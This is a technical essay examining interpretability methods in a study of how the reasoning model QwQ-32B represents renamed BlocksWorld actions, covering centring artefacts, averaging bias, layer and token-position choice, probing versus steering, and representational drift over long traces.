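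Averaging over namings removes these meanings only if they are independent across namings. For example, knowing that "attack" means picking up in naming 1 should not help predict what sort of word means picking up in naming 9. The published word lists don't meet this condition.

The most obvious flaw is a repetition: "whisper" means picking up in both naming 5 and naming 13. This matters little by itself. If the word parts have length 1 and are otherwise independent, repeating one of them raises the length of their average from 0.27 to 0.29. Patterns that run through many namings matter more:

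| Naming | Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | construct | demolish | reinforce | collapse |
| 12 | broadcast | receive | encrypt | decode |
| 14 | question | resolve | interweave | liberate |
| 15 | summon | dismiss | fold | unravel |

In each row, the words for picking up and putting down are opposites or counterparts. The same is true of "plant" and "harvest" in naming 10, "prosecute" and "acquit" in naming 11, and arguably "attack" and "succumb" in naming 1. The word for picking up often refers to starting something, and the word for putting down to ending it. Words for stacking tend to suggest joining ("weave", "entangle", "interweave"), while words for unstacking suggest release ("divest", "unmask", "liberate", "unravel").

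These patterns may come from how the lists were made. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Claude to generate the alternative namings, and a language model asked to rename a pair of opposite actions could easily produce another pair of opposites.

As a rough example, suppose that every word part has length 1 and that half of the 14 words for picking up have a component of 0.6 in a direction for "starting something". Averaging the word parts leaves a component of 0.3 in that direction, while the parts that are independent across words shrink to a combined length of about 0.24. Adding more namings of the same kind would shrink the independent part further, but not the 0.3 component. The cross-naming vectors for picking up and putting down could then differ partly because "starting" and "ending" differ in ordinary English.

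The leak is clearest for the predicate "on". In all 14 namings, its word is a verb ending in "-s", such as "craves", "harmonizes" or "orbits". No other predicate has a word of this form. Averaging would not weaken a direction that marks such verbs, and that direction would help distinguish "on" from the other predicates even if QwQ-32B had learned nothing about blocks.

In some namings, the words fit their roles. Naming 13 uses "entangle" for stacking a block, "unburdened" for a block with nothing on it and "hollow" for an empty hand. QwQ-32B solved more puzzles in this naming than in any other except naming 3. That could be a coincidence, but a model could make some progress on its puzzles by taking the words literally.

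Lindsey's "Tell me about" prompt could be used to measure how much of these words' ordinary meaning remains after their vectors are centred and averaged. The averaged vector could then be compared with the cross-naming vector.

A better design would prevent the leak by rotating the words across four versions of the naming, so that "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" each name every action once. Every word would then contribute equally to the average for every action, and centring would remove that shared contribution. If the contributions of word and action are additive, four rotated versions would cancel the words' ordinary meanings exactly, while 14 unrelated namings can do so only approximately.

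### Why different actions come out as opposites

Centring creates negative similarities by itself. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from the definition. Take $k$ centred vectors from one naming. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. If each has length $\ell$ and the average cosine between two different ones is $\bar{c}$, multiplying out the square gives

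$$0 = k\ell^2 + k(k-1)\,\ell^2\,\bar{c} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{c} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average cosine is therefore −1/3 for the four actions and −1/4 for the five predicates, even if the original vectors are pure noise.

A related constraint applies when one compares a centred vector with the four cross-naming vectors, which also sum to zero. If these four vectors have equal lengths, their cosines with the centred vector must sum to zero as well. For example, if "attack" has a cosine of 0.6 with the average vector for picking up, its cosines with the other three average vectors must have a mean of −0.2. If the cosine with picking up rises to 0.75, that mean must fall to −0.25, regardless of the model's activations.

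Kharlapenko and colleagues found that similarities between different actions become increasingly negative during reasoning, and they interpret this as a sign that the model actively differentiates between them. But if the lengths are about equal, a rise in similarity for the same action forces this fall, so only the rise needs an explanation. Real lengths are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the rise only partly forces the negative values, and individual pairs of actions can still differ in informative ways.

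Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier with brain scans. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) simulated the brain's response to faces and houses in two separate recordings. The simulation set the correlation between the two responses to faces at 0.7 and all other correlations at 0.3, so that only faces had a reliable pattern of their own. It then subtracted the mean response within each recording. Afterwards, the two responses to houses were exactly as correlated as the two responses to faces, and faces and houses were negatively correlated. With these settings and equal variances, the correlations work out to about 0.29 within each category and −0.29 between them.

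The same thing could happen in the puzzle. Suppose QwQ-32B develops a distinctive vector $\mathbf{c}$ for picking up and none for the other three actions. Centring gives picking up the vector $\frac{3}{4}\mathbf{c}$ and each of the other actions $-\frac{1}{4}\mathbf{c}$. Without noise, every action would match its counterparts in other namings perfectly, although the model has learned to represent only one of them. Comparing the lengths of the centred vectors might reveal this, but reporting the similarity for each action separately wouldn't.

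Garrido and colleagues recommend leaving out the subtraction in most cases but allow exceptions, including data in which all conditions are very strongly correlated. Hidden states probably qualify because they share a large component. With or without centring, actions are distinguishable if vectors for the same action are more similar than vectors for different actions.

It is harder to say which negative values in real data are artefacts. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* discusses a similar correction for brain scans, in which the signal common to the whole brain is removed. In simulations, this correction clearly introduces negative correlations. Researchers have no reference to check real recordings against, and their studies have often reached different conclusions. With language models, researchers can at least repeat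 every comparison without centring, or with random vectors of the same lengths.

Kharlapenko and colleagues report a similarity of about +0.2 between different actions when they compare naming 1 directly with the other namings, which doesn't fit this arithmetic. For centred vectors of equal length, this average should be minus one third of the similarity for the same action, and therefore negative. They attribute the +0.2 to stacking and unstacking, whose vectors are closer to each other than to the rest, but a close pair among centred vectors lowers the other similarities. For example, if stacking and unstacking coincide and the other two actions both point the opposite way, two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have −1, which still averages −1/3.

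Unequal lengths could explain the number only in an extreme case. If $s$ is the average similarity for the same action and $d$ the average for different actions, four centred vectors in each naming always satisfy $s + 3d \leq 1$. A $d$ of 0.2 would therefore require an $s$ of at most 0.4 and vectors of very unequal length. The paper doesn't make clear whether the vectors from naming 1 were centred, but centring only the other side still gives a negative $d$ if those vectors have equal lengths. The plotted vectors may have been centred across all nine actions and predicates. The four action vectors would then no longer sum to zero, and could share a component that makes them similar. The paper doesn't settle the question, so the level of these similarities is best left uninterpreted for now.

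### Comparing a vector with an average that contains it

Kharlapenko and colleagues also compare the vectors from each naming with the cross-naming vectors, which are averages over 14 namings. They don't state whether they left the naming being compared out of the average. If it was included, some of the similarity comes from comparing a vector with itself.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for vectors that have nothing in common. Take 14 independent vectors of length 1, which are nearly at right angles to one another. Their average has length $1/\sqrt{14}$. The dot product of any one of them with the average is $1/14$, because only its own contribution counts. The cosine is therefore

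$$\frac{1/14}{1/\sqrt{14}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.27$$

A similarity of 0.27 with the cross-naming vector could thus mean that there is no shared representation at all. The same arithmetic gives the expected values when the vectors do have something in common:

| Cosine between any two namings | Cosine with the average of all 14 | Cosine with the average of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
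| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Including the tested naming in the average therefore matters most when similarity is low, and hardly at all when it is high. The table also shows that even when the average excludes the tested naming, the cosine with the average is higher than the cosine between two namings, because averaging reduces noise. A cosine of 0.5 with the average of the other 13 corresponds to only 0.3 between individual namings.

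The bias would also change with the timestamp. The cross-naming vectors in this comparison come from token 7,000, so a vector from token 7,000 would be one of the 14 in the average. A vector from token 2,000 would not, but the average would include the token-7,000 vector for the same word in the same naming. If these two vectors grow more alike as their timestamps get closer, the measured similarity would rise towards token 7,000 even without any convergence between namings.

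A simple remedy is to leave the tested item out of the average. Dumas and colleagues scored dictionary definitions by their similarity to an average definition, and when they scored one of the reference definitions, they averaged only the others. For the puzzle, each naming would need its own cross-naming vector, computed from the other 13. When the action is picking up, the vector for naming 5 would also have to exclude naming 13, since both use "whisper".

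The comparison between plain BlocksWorld and the cross-naming vectors avoids the problem if the average contains only the renamed puzzles, which seems to be the case. The word lists could still cause leakage, because "pick up" and "put down" are opposites in ordinary English.

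## Choosing the layer, the token position and the moment

QwQ-32B has 64 layers, and Kharlapenko and colleagues took readings every 200 tokens, so the first 10,000 tokens of the traces in naming 1 alone give 3,200 vectors for "attack". Reading the token before the word, or the whole sentence around it, gives even more. These vectors can differ greatly in what they contain and in how they affect the model when a researcher puts them back into it. Researchers have to choose a few, and choosing them by looking at the results can make the results look better than they are.

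### Where the actions separate

Kharlapenko and colleagues chose their layer by looking at PCA plots of the action vectors from all namings at token 7,000, with one plot for each of a range of layers. In the lower layers, the vectors for picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking were mixed together. Around layers 20–30, they separated into groups, with "attack" and "illuminate" in the same group. The separation changed little after layer 40, so they used that layer for their comparisons. They repeated the analysis at layer 30 and found no significant difference.

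The plots are less informative about layers below 20, because the vectors can encode a role in a direction along which they vary little. At layer 10, for example, the ordinary meanings of the words might spread the vectors widely in many directions, while the role shifts them slightly in one direction where nothing else varies. The actions would then look mixed together on the plot, but a probe could separate them without error. Layers 20–30 are therefore where the roles become a major difference between the vectors, either because the roles get stronger or because the ordinary meanings get weaker. Training a probe on some namings and testing it on the others at each layer would show where the roles first become readable.

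The choice of layer 40 is also slightly circular. Different namings agree at this layer at token 7,000, and one of the paper's main findings is that agreement between namings grows until about token 7,000. Choosing the layer this way can't create the growth, but it may favour the late timestamps a little.

### Choosing a layer by its effect

A layer can also be chosen for what its vectors do to the model's output. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for habits of reasoning, such as expressing uncertainty and backtracking (dropping one approach for another). They worked with three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger model R1:

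1. They collected reasoning traces on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the stretches of text that show each behaviour.
2. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states over the stretches with one label and subtracted the average over the full dataset. This gave one candidate vector per behaviour and layer.
3. They estimated how much adding each candidate would change the model's prediction of the next token.
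4. They kept the layer with the largest estimated change, leaving out the earliest layers.

The third step uses attribution patching, a shortcut that avoids running the model again for every layer. It multiplies the candidate vector $\mathbf{u}_\ell$ by the slope of some measure $L$ of the model's output:

$$\Delta L \approx \mathbf{u}_\ell \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}$$

If the candidate is (2, 1) and the slopes are 0.3 and −0.1, the estimated change is 0.5. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes at all layers. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because it treats the model as linear.

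The paper describes its measure as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or how far one probability distribution is from another. If that is the divergence from the unmodified run, the description can't be quite right. That divergence is zero before anything is added and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and every estimate would be zero. The published scores aren't zero, so the calculation must differ somehow from the description.

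The scores peak in the middle layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours they steered. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they chose layer 29 of 48 for three behaviours and layer 24 for the fourth. They left out the earliest layers because vectors there mostly represent particular tokens. The need to exclude them shows a weakness of the score, which measures how much the prediction changes but not whether it changes in the intended way. They therefore also steered the models on 50 new tasks, where adding the backtracking vector produced more backtracking and subtracting it produced less.

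The same approach could work for the puzzle. At each layer, one could estimate how much adding the centred vector for "attack" raises the probability of "attack" when picking up is the right move. The best layer by this standard might not be layer 40.

### Reading well and steering well

A concept can be easy to read at a layer where changing it has almost no effect on the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probing and steering in three chat models with about 9 to 12 billion parameters, on the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They compared steering directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

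The table gives part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The steering effect is the change in the model's preference for true answers or positive words, on a logarithmic scale.

| Layer (of 32) | Truth: AUROC | Truth: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
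| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From layer 10 to layer 28, a probe reads truth almost equally well, but the effect of steering falls from 0.455 to nearly nothing. Sentiment is just as readable in the late layers, and steering it works best there. The permitted disturbance was set separately for each layer, so the steering effects aren't perfectly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The model may have already used the information about truth by the late layers, so that it remains in the residual stream but has little further effect.

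If representations of actions behave like those of truth, activations at layer 40 of QwQ-32B could still separate clearly by action many layers after the model last uses that information. Clean separation therefore helps a researcher choose which layer to read, but it is much weaker evidence about where to intervene.

Probing and steering differ in their best direction as well as their best layer. In an invented example, the means of two classes of hidden states differ by 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the standard deviations within each class are also 4 and 1. Relative to that spread, both coordinates separate the classes equally well, so a good probe gives less weight to the noisier first coordinate. The best probe direction is (1, 4), whose cosine with the mean difference, (4, 1), is only 0.47. Adding the probe direction to a hidden state mostly changes the second coordinate,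 although the classes differ mostly in the first.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

Here $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the difference between the class means, $\Sigma$ describes the spread within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the spread, while a very large one leaves the plain mean difference. Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance within the classes. Its AUROC was then 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with a direction much closer to the mean difference. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, and the exception was at a layer where steering barely worked. For the concept of truth, the best probe direction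 changed the model's preference only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

The vectors in the puzzle study are mean differences. Subtracting the average over four actions gives

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a = \mathbf{r}_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{a'}\mathbf{r}_{a'} = \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\mathbf{r}_a - \text{average of the other three}\right)$$

so they belong to the kind of direction that steers well. They aren't the best readers, however. A low cosine between the vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" doesn't mean that a probe would fail to recognise picking up in both.

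Two probes can be equally accurate and still read different things, so good accuracy doesn't establish that a probe has found the only direction for a concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones. On a set of Reddit paragraphs, the mean difference did almost as well as trained classifiers, but the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.5. Across their datasets, the fifth of questions that the mean difference ranked most rhetorical overlapped by only about 40% with the classifiers' top fifth.

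### Combining layers

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to read several at once. A researcher can join the hidden states of several layers into one long vector and train a single probe on it, or train a probe for each layer and add up the scores:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, \mathbf{w}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{h}_\ell$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ determine how much each layer counts. A reader that weights layers this way can detect one concept in the lower layers and another in the upper ones. Averaging over layers also reduces noise, but only to a limited extent, because each layer passes on most of its input and readings from neighbouring layers tend to have the same errors.

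Combining layers in one probe increases the risk of overfitting. A hidden state in QwQ-32B has about 5,000 entries, so a probe on eight layers has about 40,000 weights, while four actions in 14 namings give only 56 vectors per layer at any one timestamp. Such a probe can fit even random labels perfectly, so only a test on namings left out of training is informative. A combined probe also doesn't show where in the model the concept appears unless one looks at its weights, and these can be arbitrary when neighbouring layers carry the same information.

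Averaging the hidden states themselves over layers is usually a bad idea, because the vector for a concept can rotate from layer to layer. Suppose one layer writes a vector of length 1 and later layers add three more of the same length, with all four at right angles to one another. The sum has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the original vector, although nothing has been erased. Later layers can also remove a component or rewrite it in another direction. For this reason, Kharlapenko and colleagues computed a separate vector for each layer and put each one back at the layer it came from.

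Steering can use many layers too. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives every layer its own vector. Steering all layers worked best for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.3-70B, steering around 70 layers worked best, but steering half of them worked about as well. This is practical for controlling a model, but success with 70 layers is little evidence of which of them represents the concept.

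### When the best layer is chosen on the test data

Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates a result, even if the researcher measures every layer honestly. Suppose a vector has no effect, and the measured change in accuracy at each layer is noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The expected change at a layer chosen beforehand is zero. If the researcher instead picks the best of four independent layers, the expected gain is 3.1 points, and with ten layers it is 4.6. Real layers aren't independent, so some inflation remains but it is smaller than these figures.

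In the puzzle study, for example, Kharlapenko and colleagues list the largest gain in accuracy for each naming from steering at layers 20, 30, 40 or 50. These gains average 4.0 points for cross-naming vectors. When they use one layer for all namings, the average gains they report as significant are between 1.4 and 1.8 points. They state that the larger figures are maxima, and suggest that different namings respond at different depths. That may be true, but noise would produce the same pattern, because the layer with the largest gain would vary by chance from one naming to another.

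One can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting the result on another. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their main layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth, and afterwards tried ten depths. When they chose the best layer on half of the held-out examples and measured it on the other half, it beat the planned layer by at most 0.006 AUROC. Choosing after the fact does little harm when there are thousands of examples and probing works almost equally well across many layers. It does more harm with about 100 puzzles per naming, where a single puzzle changes the result by about a percentage point. For the puzzle, one could choose the layer on seven namings and report the result on the other seven.

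### What each position can know

The position matters because of causal attention, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A hidden state never contains anything from later text, although it can contain a prediction of it. Take the sentence "I attack Block B because province Block B is true", written in naming 1:

| Position | Text it can draw on | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
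| The token before "attack" | The puzzle and the trace so far | The choice that the model is about to write |
| "att" | The same, plus half the name | Little about the complete word |
| "ack" | The complete name | The action, with the block at most predicted |
| The last token of the sentence | The whole sentence | The block and the reason, mixed with preparation for the next sentence |
| The average over the sentence | A different amount at each token | Whatever the tokens have in common |

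Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over the token before a labelled stretch and up to ten tokens of the stretch itself, to capture both the point where a behaviour is selected and the behaviour as it happens. Kharlapenko and colleagues probably included the token before an action's name for the same reason, since the two papers share an author and Kharlapenko's puzzle study cites Venhoff's paper for its centring.

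The best position can lie well before the words in question. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a backtracking direction in a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They took hidden states from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before the model started to backtrack, before the change is visible in the text. A direction computed from the original Llama model on the same kind of text made the reasoning model backtrack when they added it, but didn't make the original model backtrack. The direction evidently existed before reasoning training, which gave it a new use, so a direction's meaning depends on the rest of the model as well as on the vector.

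An offset of 8 to 13 tokens would be risky for "attack", because in a trace that lists moves one after another, the position ten tokens earlier may belong to a different action. Searching over offsets also adds another choice that, like the layer, can be tuned on the test data.

Token positions can differ greatly even when the same information is available at each. Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted vectors for 512 concepts from prompts that all end in the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the full text of the request, and none adds anything about the concept. The table shows how often steering Llama-3.1-8B succeeded with vectors from each position.

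| Token | Fears | Moods | All five groups of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |

A researcher who tried only the closing marker would wrongly conclude that Llama has no usable direction for most fears, because usable directions appear two tokens earlier. Causal attention limits what a hidden state can contain, but within that limit, its contents depend on what the model has learned to do at that token.

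Davarmanesh and colleagues then used the model's attention to choose the token. At each layer, they took whichever of the four tokens attended most to the words introducing the concept, and the overall success rate rose to 78.2%. In the puzzle, one could similarly give more weight to mentions of "attack" that attend strongly to the rule defining it. The model is presumably working out or checking what the word does at those mentions, but the plain average weights all mentions equally.

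### The last token or an average

Several studies have compared the last token of a passage with an average over all its tokens, a choice known as pooling. They disagree, mostly because they read different things:

- Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, planning and toxicity. Most passages were 300–500 tokens long, and probes read them in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.
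- Sadeghi and Becker compared rules for the truth of short answers and the sentiment of reviews.
- Yao and colleagues read rhetorical questions in tweets and Reddit paragraphs, with two larger models.
- Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They tested whether captions of similar images had similar hidden states, using a score called alignment that is 1 for a perfect match.

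| Study and task | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, 17 concepts | AUROC 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truth | AUROC 0.957–0.969 | Lower by 0.007–0.016 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment | AUROC 0.968–0.983 | Higher by 0.006–0.015 |
| Yao and colleagues, rhetorical questions, deeper layers | AUROC about 0.8 with the mean difference | Generally lower, and less stable |
| Wang and colleagues, 128 generated tokens | Alignment below the average's | Alignment 0.410 |

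The differences mostly depend on where the evidence is in the text. Often an answer can't be judged true or false until its last words, so including earlier tokens dilutes the average. The sentiment of a review is spread over the whole text, and averaging did slightly better there, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yao and colleagues found the two rules about equal in the early layers, perhaps because little information from the rest of the passage has reached the last token by then.

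Wang and colleagues also found that averaging helps for text the model writes but not for text it reads. The average over the prompt reached an alignment of only 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Causal attention may explain this, because the early tokens of a prompt carry almost no information about the caption, while every generated token comes after all of it. On mathematics and science questions, mixing the first, middle and last thirds of the generated text also matched reference solutions better than any one third did.

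This helps when averaging over a reasoning trace, because every mention of "attack" comes after the complete rules of the puzzle. Activations at later mentions can still reflect more of the reasoning than those at earlier ones, which is one reason to average within short windows rather than over the whole trace.

Agarwal's overall averages obscure larger differences. For six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule, which uses windows of tokens, beat the last token by 0.042–0.113. The last token did better than the plain average in Llama (0.777 against 0.767) and worse in Mistral (0.751 against 0.768). Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well the plain average performed, which may slightly favour averages, but the ranking of the rules hardly changed at other layers. How the direction was computed mattered about nine times as much as the choice between the best rule and the last token.

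The concepts most relevant to the puzzle are those that depend on a few words in a passage, such as causation and hedging. They had the lowest scores, averaging around 0.4, where guessing would give 0.5. Agarwal concludes that the models don't represent these concepts in a form that a linear probe can read, but the scores are weak evidence for this because the test passages may have lowered them. The negative passages are copies of the positive ones with the words that signal the concept removed or replaced. If the probe was trained on one copy and tested on the other, it had seen an almost identical passage with the opposite label, which alone could push the score below 0.5.

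None of these comparisons tests the puzzle study's method of averaging over the mentions of one word. They concern properties of a whole passage, such as whether a review is positive, and an action such as picking up is not a property of any whole passage in a trace. Reading at the word itself therefore seems the natural starting point for an action. It would still be useful to compute separate vectors for the token before the name, the last token of the name and the last token of the sentence, to see whether the namings converge equally at all three positions.

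### Directions that change meaning over a context

A direction can also be right at one point in a text and wrong later. The clearest evidence comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones, then tracked the model's representations of particular statements along these directions through a conversation.

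Statements that the model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could end up represented as non-factual, and vice versa. These reversals were specific to the subject of the conversation, and representations of unrelated general knowledge mostly changed little. This makes it unlikely that long contexts simply blur the hidden states or shift all of them together.

A direction that seems to represent truth may instead represent answering "yes" or some other habit of responding. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also used directions chosen to separate factuality from such superficial patterns, and the reversals remained. They occurred in different model families and at different layers. Replaying a conversation scripted by another model had similar effects, but including a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest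 that the conversation cues the model to play a role and that its representations adapt to that role.

Suppose that at the start of a conversation, a probe scores true statements +2 and false ones −2, so it is always right. After a long conversation, the scores have swapped for statements on the conversation's subject, with true ones at −2 and false ones at +2. The probe is now always wrong about these statements, although the hidden states separate true from false as cleanly as before. It is still always right on general knowledge, so a researcher who tests it only with general questions would not notice the change.

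The reversal has two possible explanations. The direction may have come to represent something else, or it may have represented "true according to the current role" all along, in which case its meaning has stayed the same and the model's position on the statement has changed. Both explanations make the same predictions at the start of a conversation, so data from the start can't distinguish them.

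Steering with the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector tested at the start therefore needs testing again later in the conversation, even in the same model and at the same layer.

Sadeghi and Becker found a milder version of the problem within short texts. When they scored every token with a direction fitted at the last token and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.04–0.10, so the direction worked less well on earlier tokens even within a single answer or review.

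### Applying a vector from token 7,000 at token 2,000

Kharlapenko and colleagues rely on directions keeping their meaning over thousands of tokens. They compare vectors from every timestamp with cross-naming vectors from token 7,000, and in their main steering experiment they insert vectors from token 7,000 between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. The reversals seen in conversations that draw the model into a role may not carry over to reasoning about blocks. But the representations that changed in those conversations were the ones tied to the subject, and "attack" is closely tied to the subject of these traces. Kharlapenko and colleagues themselves claim that the vector for this word changes during the trace.

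Centring subtracts the average over actions, so it removes any shift in the hidden states between the two timestamps that is the same for all actions, for instance because the context is longer or the model has moved from exploring to planning. It can't remove changes that differ between actions. Suppose that late in a trace, picking up often comes at the start of a finished plan, while stacking comes at the end. The late vector for picking up would then contain something like "first step of a plan", which could be useless or misleading at token 2,000, where the model is still trying out single moves.

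The comparison of vectors has a related difficulty. If the early vector for "attack" has a low cosine with the late vector for picking up, the model may not yet have worked out the role. It may also represent the role already, in another direction. Training one probe on vectors from token 2,000 and another on vectors from token 7,000, and testing each at both timestamps on namings it hasn't seen, would distinguish the two cases. With four actions, chance is 25%, and the results might look like this:

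| Trained at | Tested at | If the role isn't there yet at 2,000 | If the role is there in another direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 25% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 7,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 7,000 | 2,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 7,000 | 7,000 | 90% | 90% |

Only the first row distinguishes the two cases. The published comparison resembles the third and fourth rows because it measures everything against vectors from token 7,000.

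In steering experiments, success is stronger evidence than failure. A late vector that does nothing when inserted at token 2,000 may still represent the action at token 7,000, where the rest of the model can use it. If it does help at token 2,000, and control vectors of the same length don't, then the model can use at least part of it at that point. Varying both the source token and the insertion token would show how large that part is. One could take vectors from tokens 2,000, 4,000 and 7,000 and insert each into the same early window, then into a late one. If later vectors represent the puzzle better, they should help more in both windows. If each vector works best near the token it came from, matching the source and insertion times matters more.

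## How the vectors change during a trace and what may explain it

As QwQ-32B works on the renamed puzzles, its vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" become more alike, although the words have little in common except that both name the action of picking up. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the model gradually builds an abstract representation of the action. But the vectors may instead become more alike because the text around the two words does, since language models mix information from nearby text into every hidden state. Researchers have debated the same two explanations for a much simpler task, in which a model follows walks on a grid of words.

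### The similarity curves

Kharlapenko and colleagues made three comparisons, using layer 40. In the first, they compared the naming-1 vectors at tokens 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 with centred vectors from every timestamp in the other namings. Similarity to the same action in other namings rises substantially during the trace and levels off near 7,000 tokens for the three later reference points, but not for token 2,000. Vectors for the same action are always more similar than vectors for different actions.

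The curves that use tokens 7,000 and 10,000 as references both level off near token 7,000, so the vectors seem to settle there. The first curve alone would not show this, because even if the vectors drifted at a steady rate, it would stop rising at token 7,000, where the vectors are compared with themselves. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the model typically stops examining single actions around this point and starts building chains of them.

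The second comparison uses the cross-naming vectors from token 7,000 as the reference. The curves for actions and predicates again rise and level off near 7,000 tokens. Similarities between different actions become more negative, largely as a result of centring.

A rising curve doesn't show that the everyday meaning of "attack" fades. Suppose that each centred vector is the sum of a role part of length $c$, which all namings share, and a word part of length $w$, which is at right angles to everything else. The cosine between two namings is then

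$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + w^2}$$

The cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.5 if the word part keeps length 1 while the role part grows from 0.5 to 1, or if the role part keeps length 1 while the word part shrinks from 2 to 1. Telling these cases apart would require reporting the lengths of the two parts, or tracking the similarity between "attack" in the trace and "attack" in ordinary text.

In the third comparison, Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how closely vectors from plain BlocksWorld resemble the cross-naming vectors from token 7,000. The similarity starts near zero and rises substantially as the plain trace goes on. They infer that the model adapts its representations whenever it reasons, even when the words already fit what they name.

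The low starting similarity is surprising because, in the plain puzzle, "pick up" has the right meaning from the first token and the prompt gives the rules. If the cross-naming vector represented grasping a clear block from the table, as Kharlapenko and colleagues intend, the plain vector should resemble it from the start. The cross-naming vector may instead represent something that develops only during a trace, such as an action's usual place in a plan. Or the model may represent the everyday sense of picking up in one direction and build the puzzle's sense in another. Plain traces are also usually short, so the later readings come from unusually long ones, probably on harder puzzles.

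### The same curves in other models

Three other reasoning models produced similar curves: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Llama Nemotron Super 49B and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. Nemotron solved only 19% of the puzzles in naming 1, and the DeepSeek model solved even fewer. Since the vectors can converge in a model that rarely solves the puzzles, convergence is not enough for success, though it might still be necessary or help a little.

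The shared plateau near 7,000 tokens is also odd. The DeepSeek model's traces average 8,500 tokens, about half as long as QwQ-32B's, so it should reach the planning phase much earlier. If the start of planning causes the plateau, its plateau should come earlier too. However, for these other models, Kharlapenko and colleagues used only reference vectors from token 7,000, which could explain why the curves flatten there.

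Kharlapenko and colleagues also gave traces written by QwQ-32B to its base model, the version from before it was trained to reason, and computed the base model's vectors at the same mentions. These vectors converge across namings almost as they do in QwQ-32B, but slightly more slowly, and they approach the plain-BlocksWorld vectors about as much. Seed-OSS-36B-Base likewise lags slightly behind its instruction-trained version. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt their representations this way, and that reasoning models differ in producing the long text that makes this adaptation possible.

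So reading a trace is enough for the vectors to change, and a model doesn't have to choose the moves itself. There are at least two possible explanations. QwQ-32B writes down much of what it infers, for example that "attack" makes "pain" true, and a base model could pick up the roles from these statements. Alternatively, the vectors could follow changes in the text itself, which contains more and more lists of moves as the trace goes on. Both models read the same words, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

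### Walks on a grid of words

The dispute over the simpler task began with Park and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B's average vectors for the words in a random walk came to mirror the grid behind it. To track this without relying on plots, they measured the Dirichlet energy, which is low when words that are neighbours on the grid have similar vectors:

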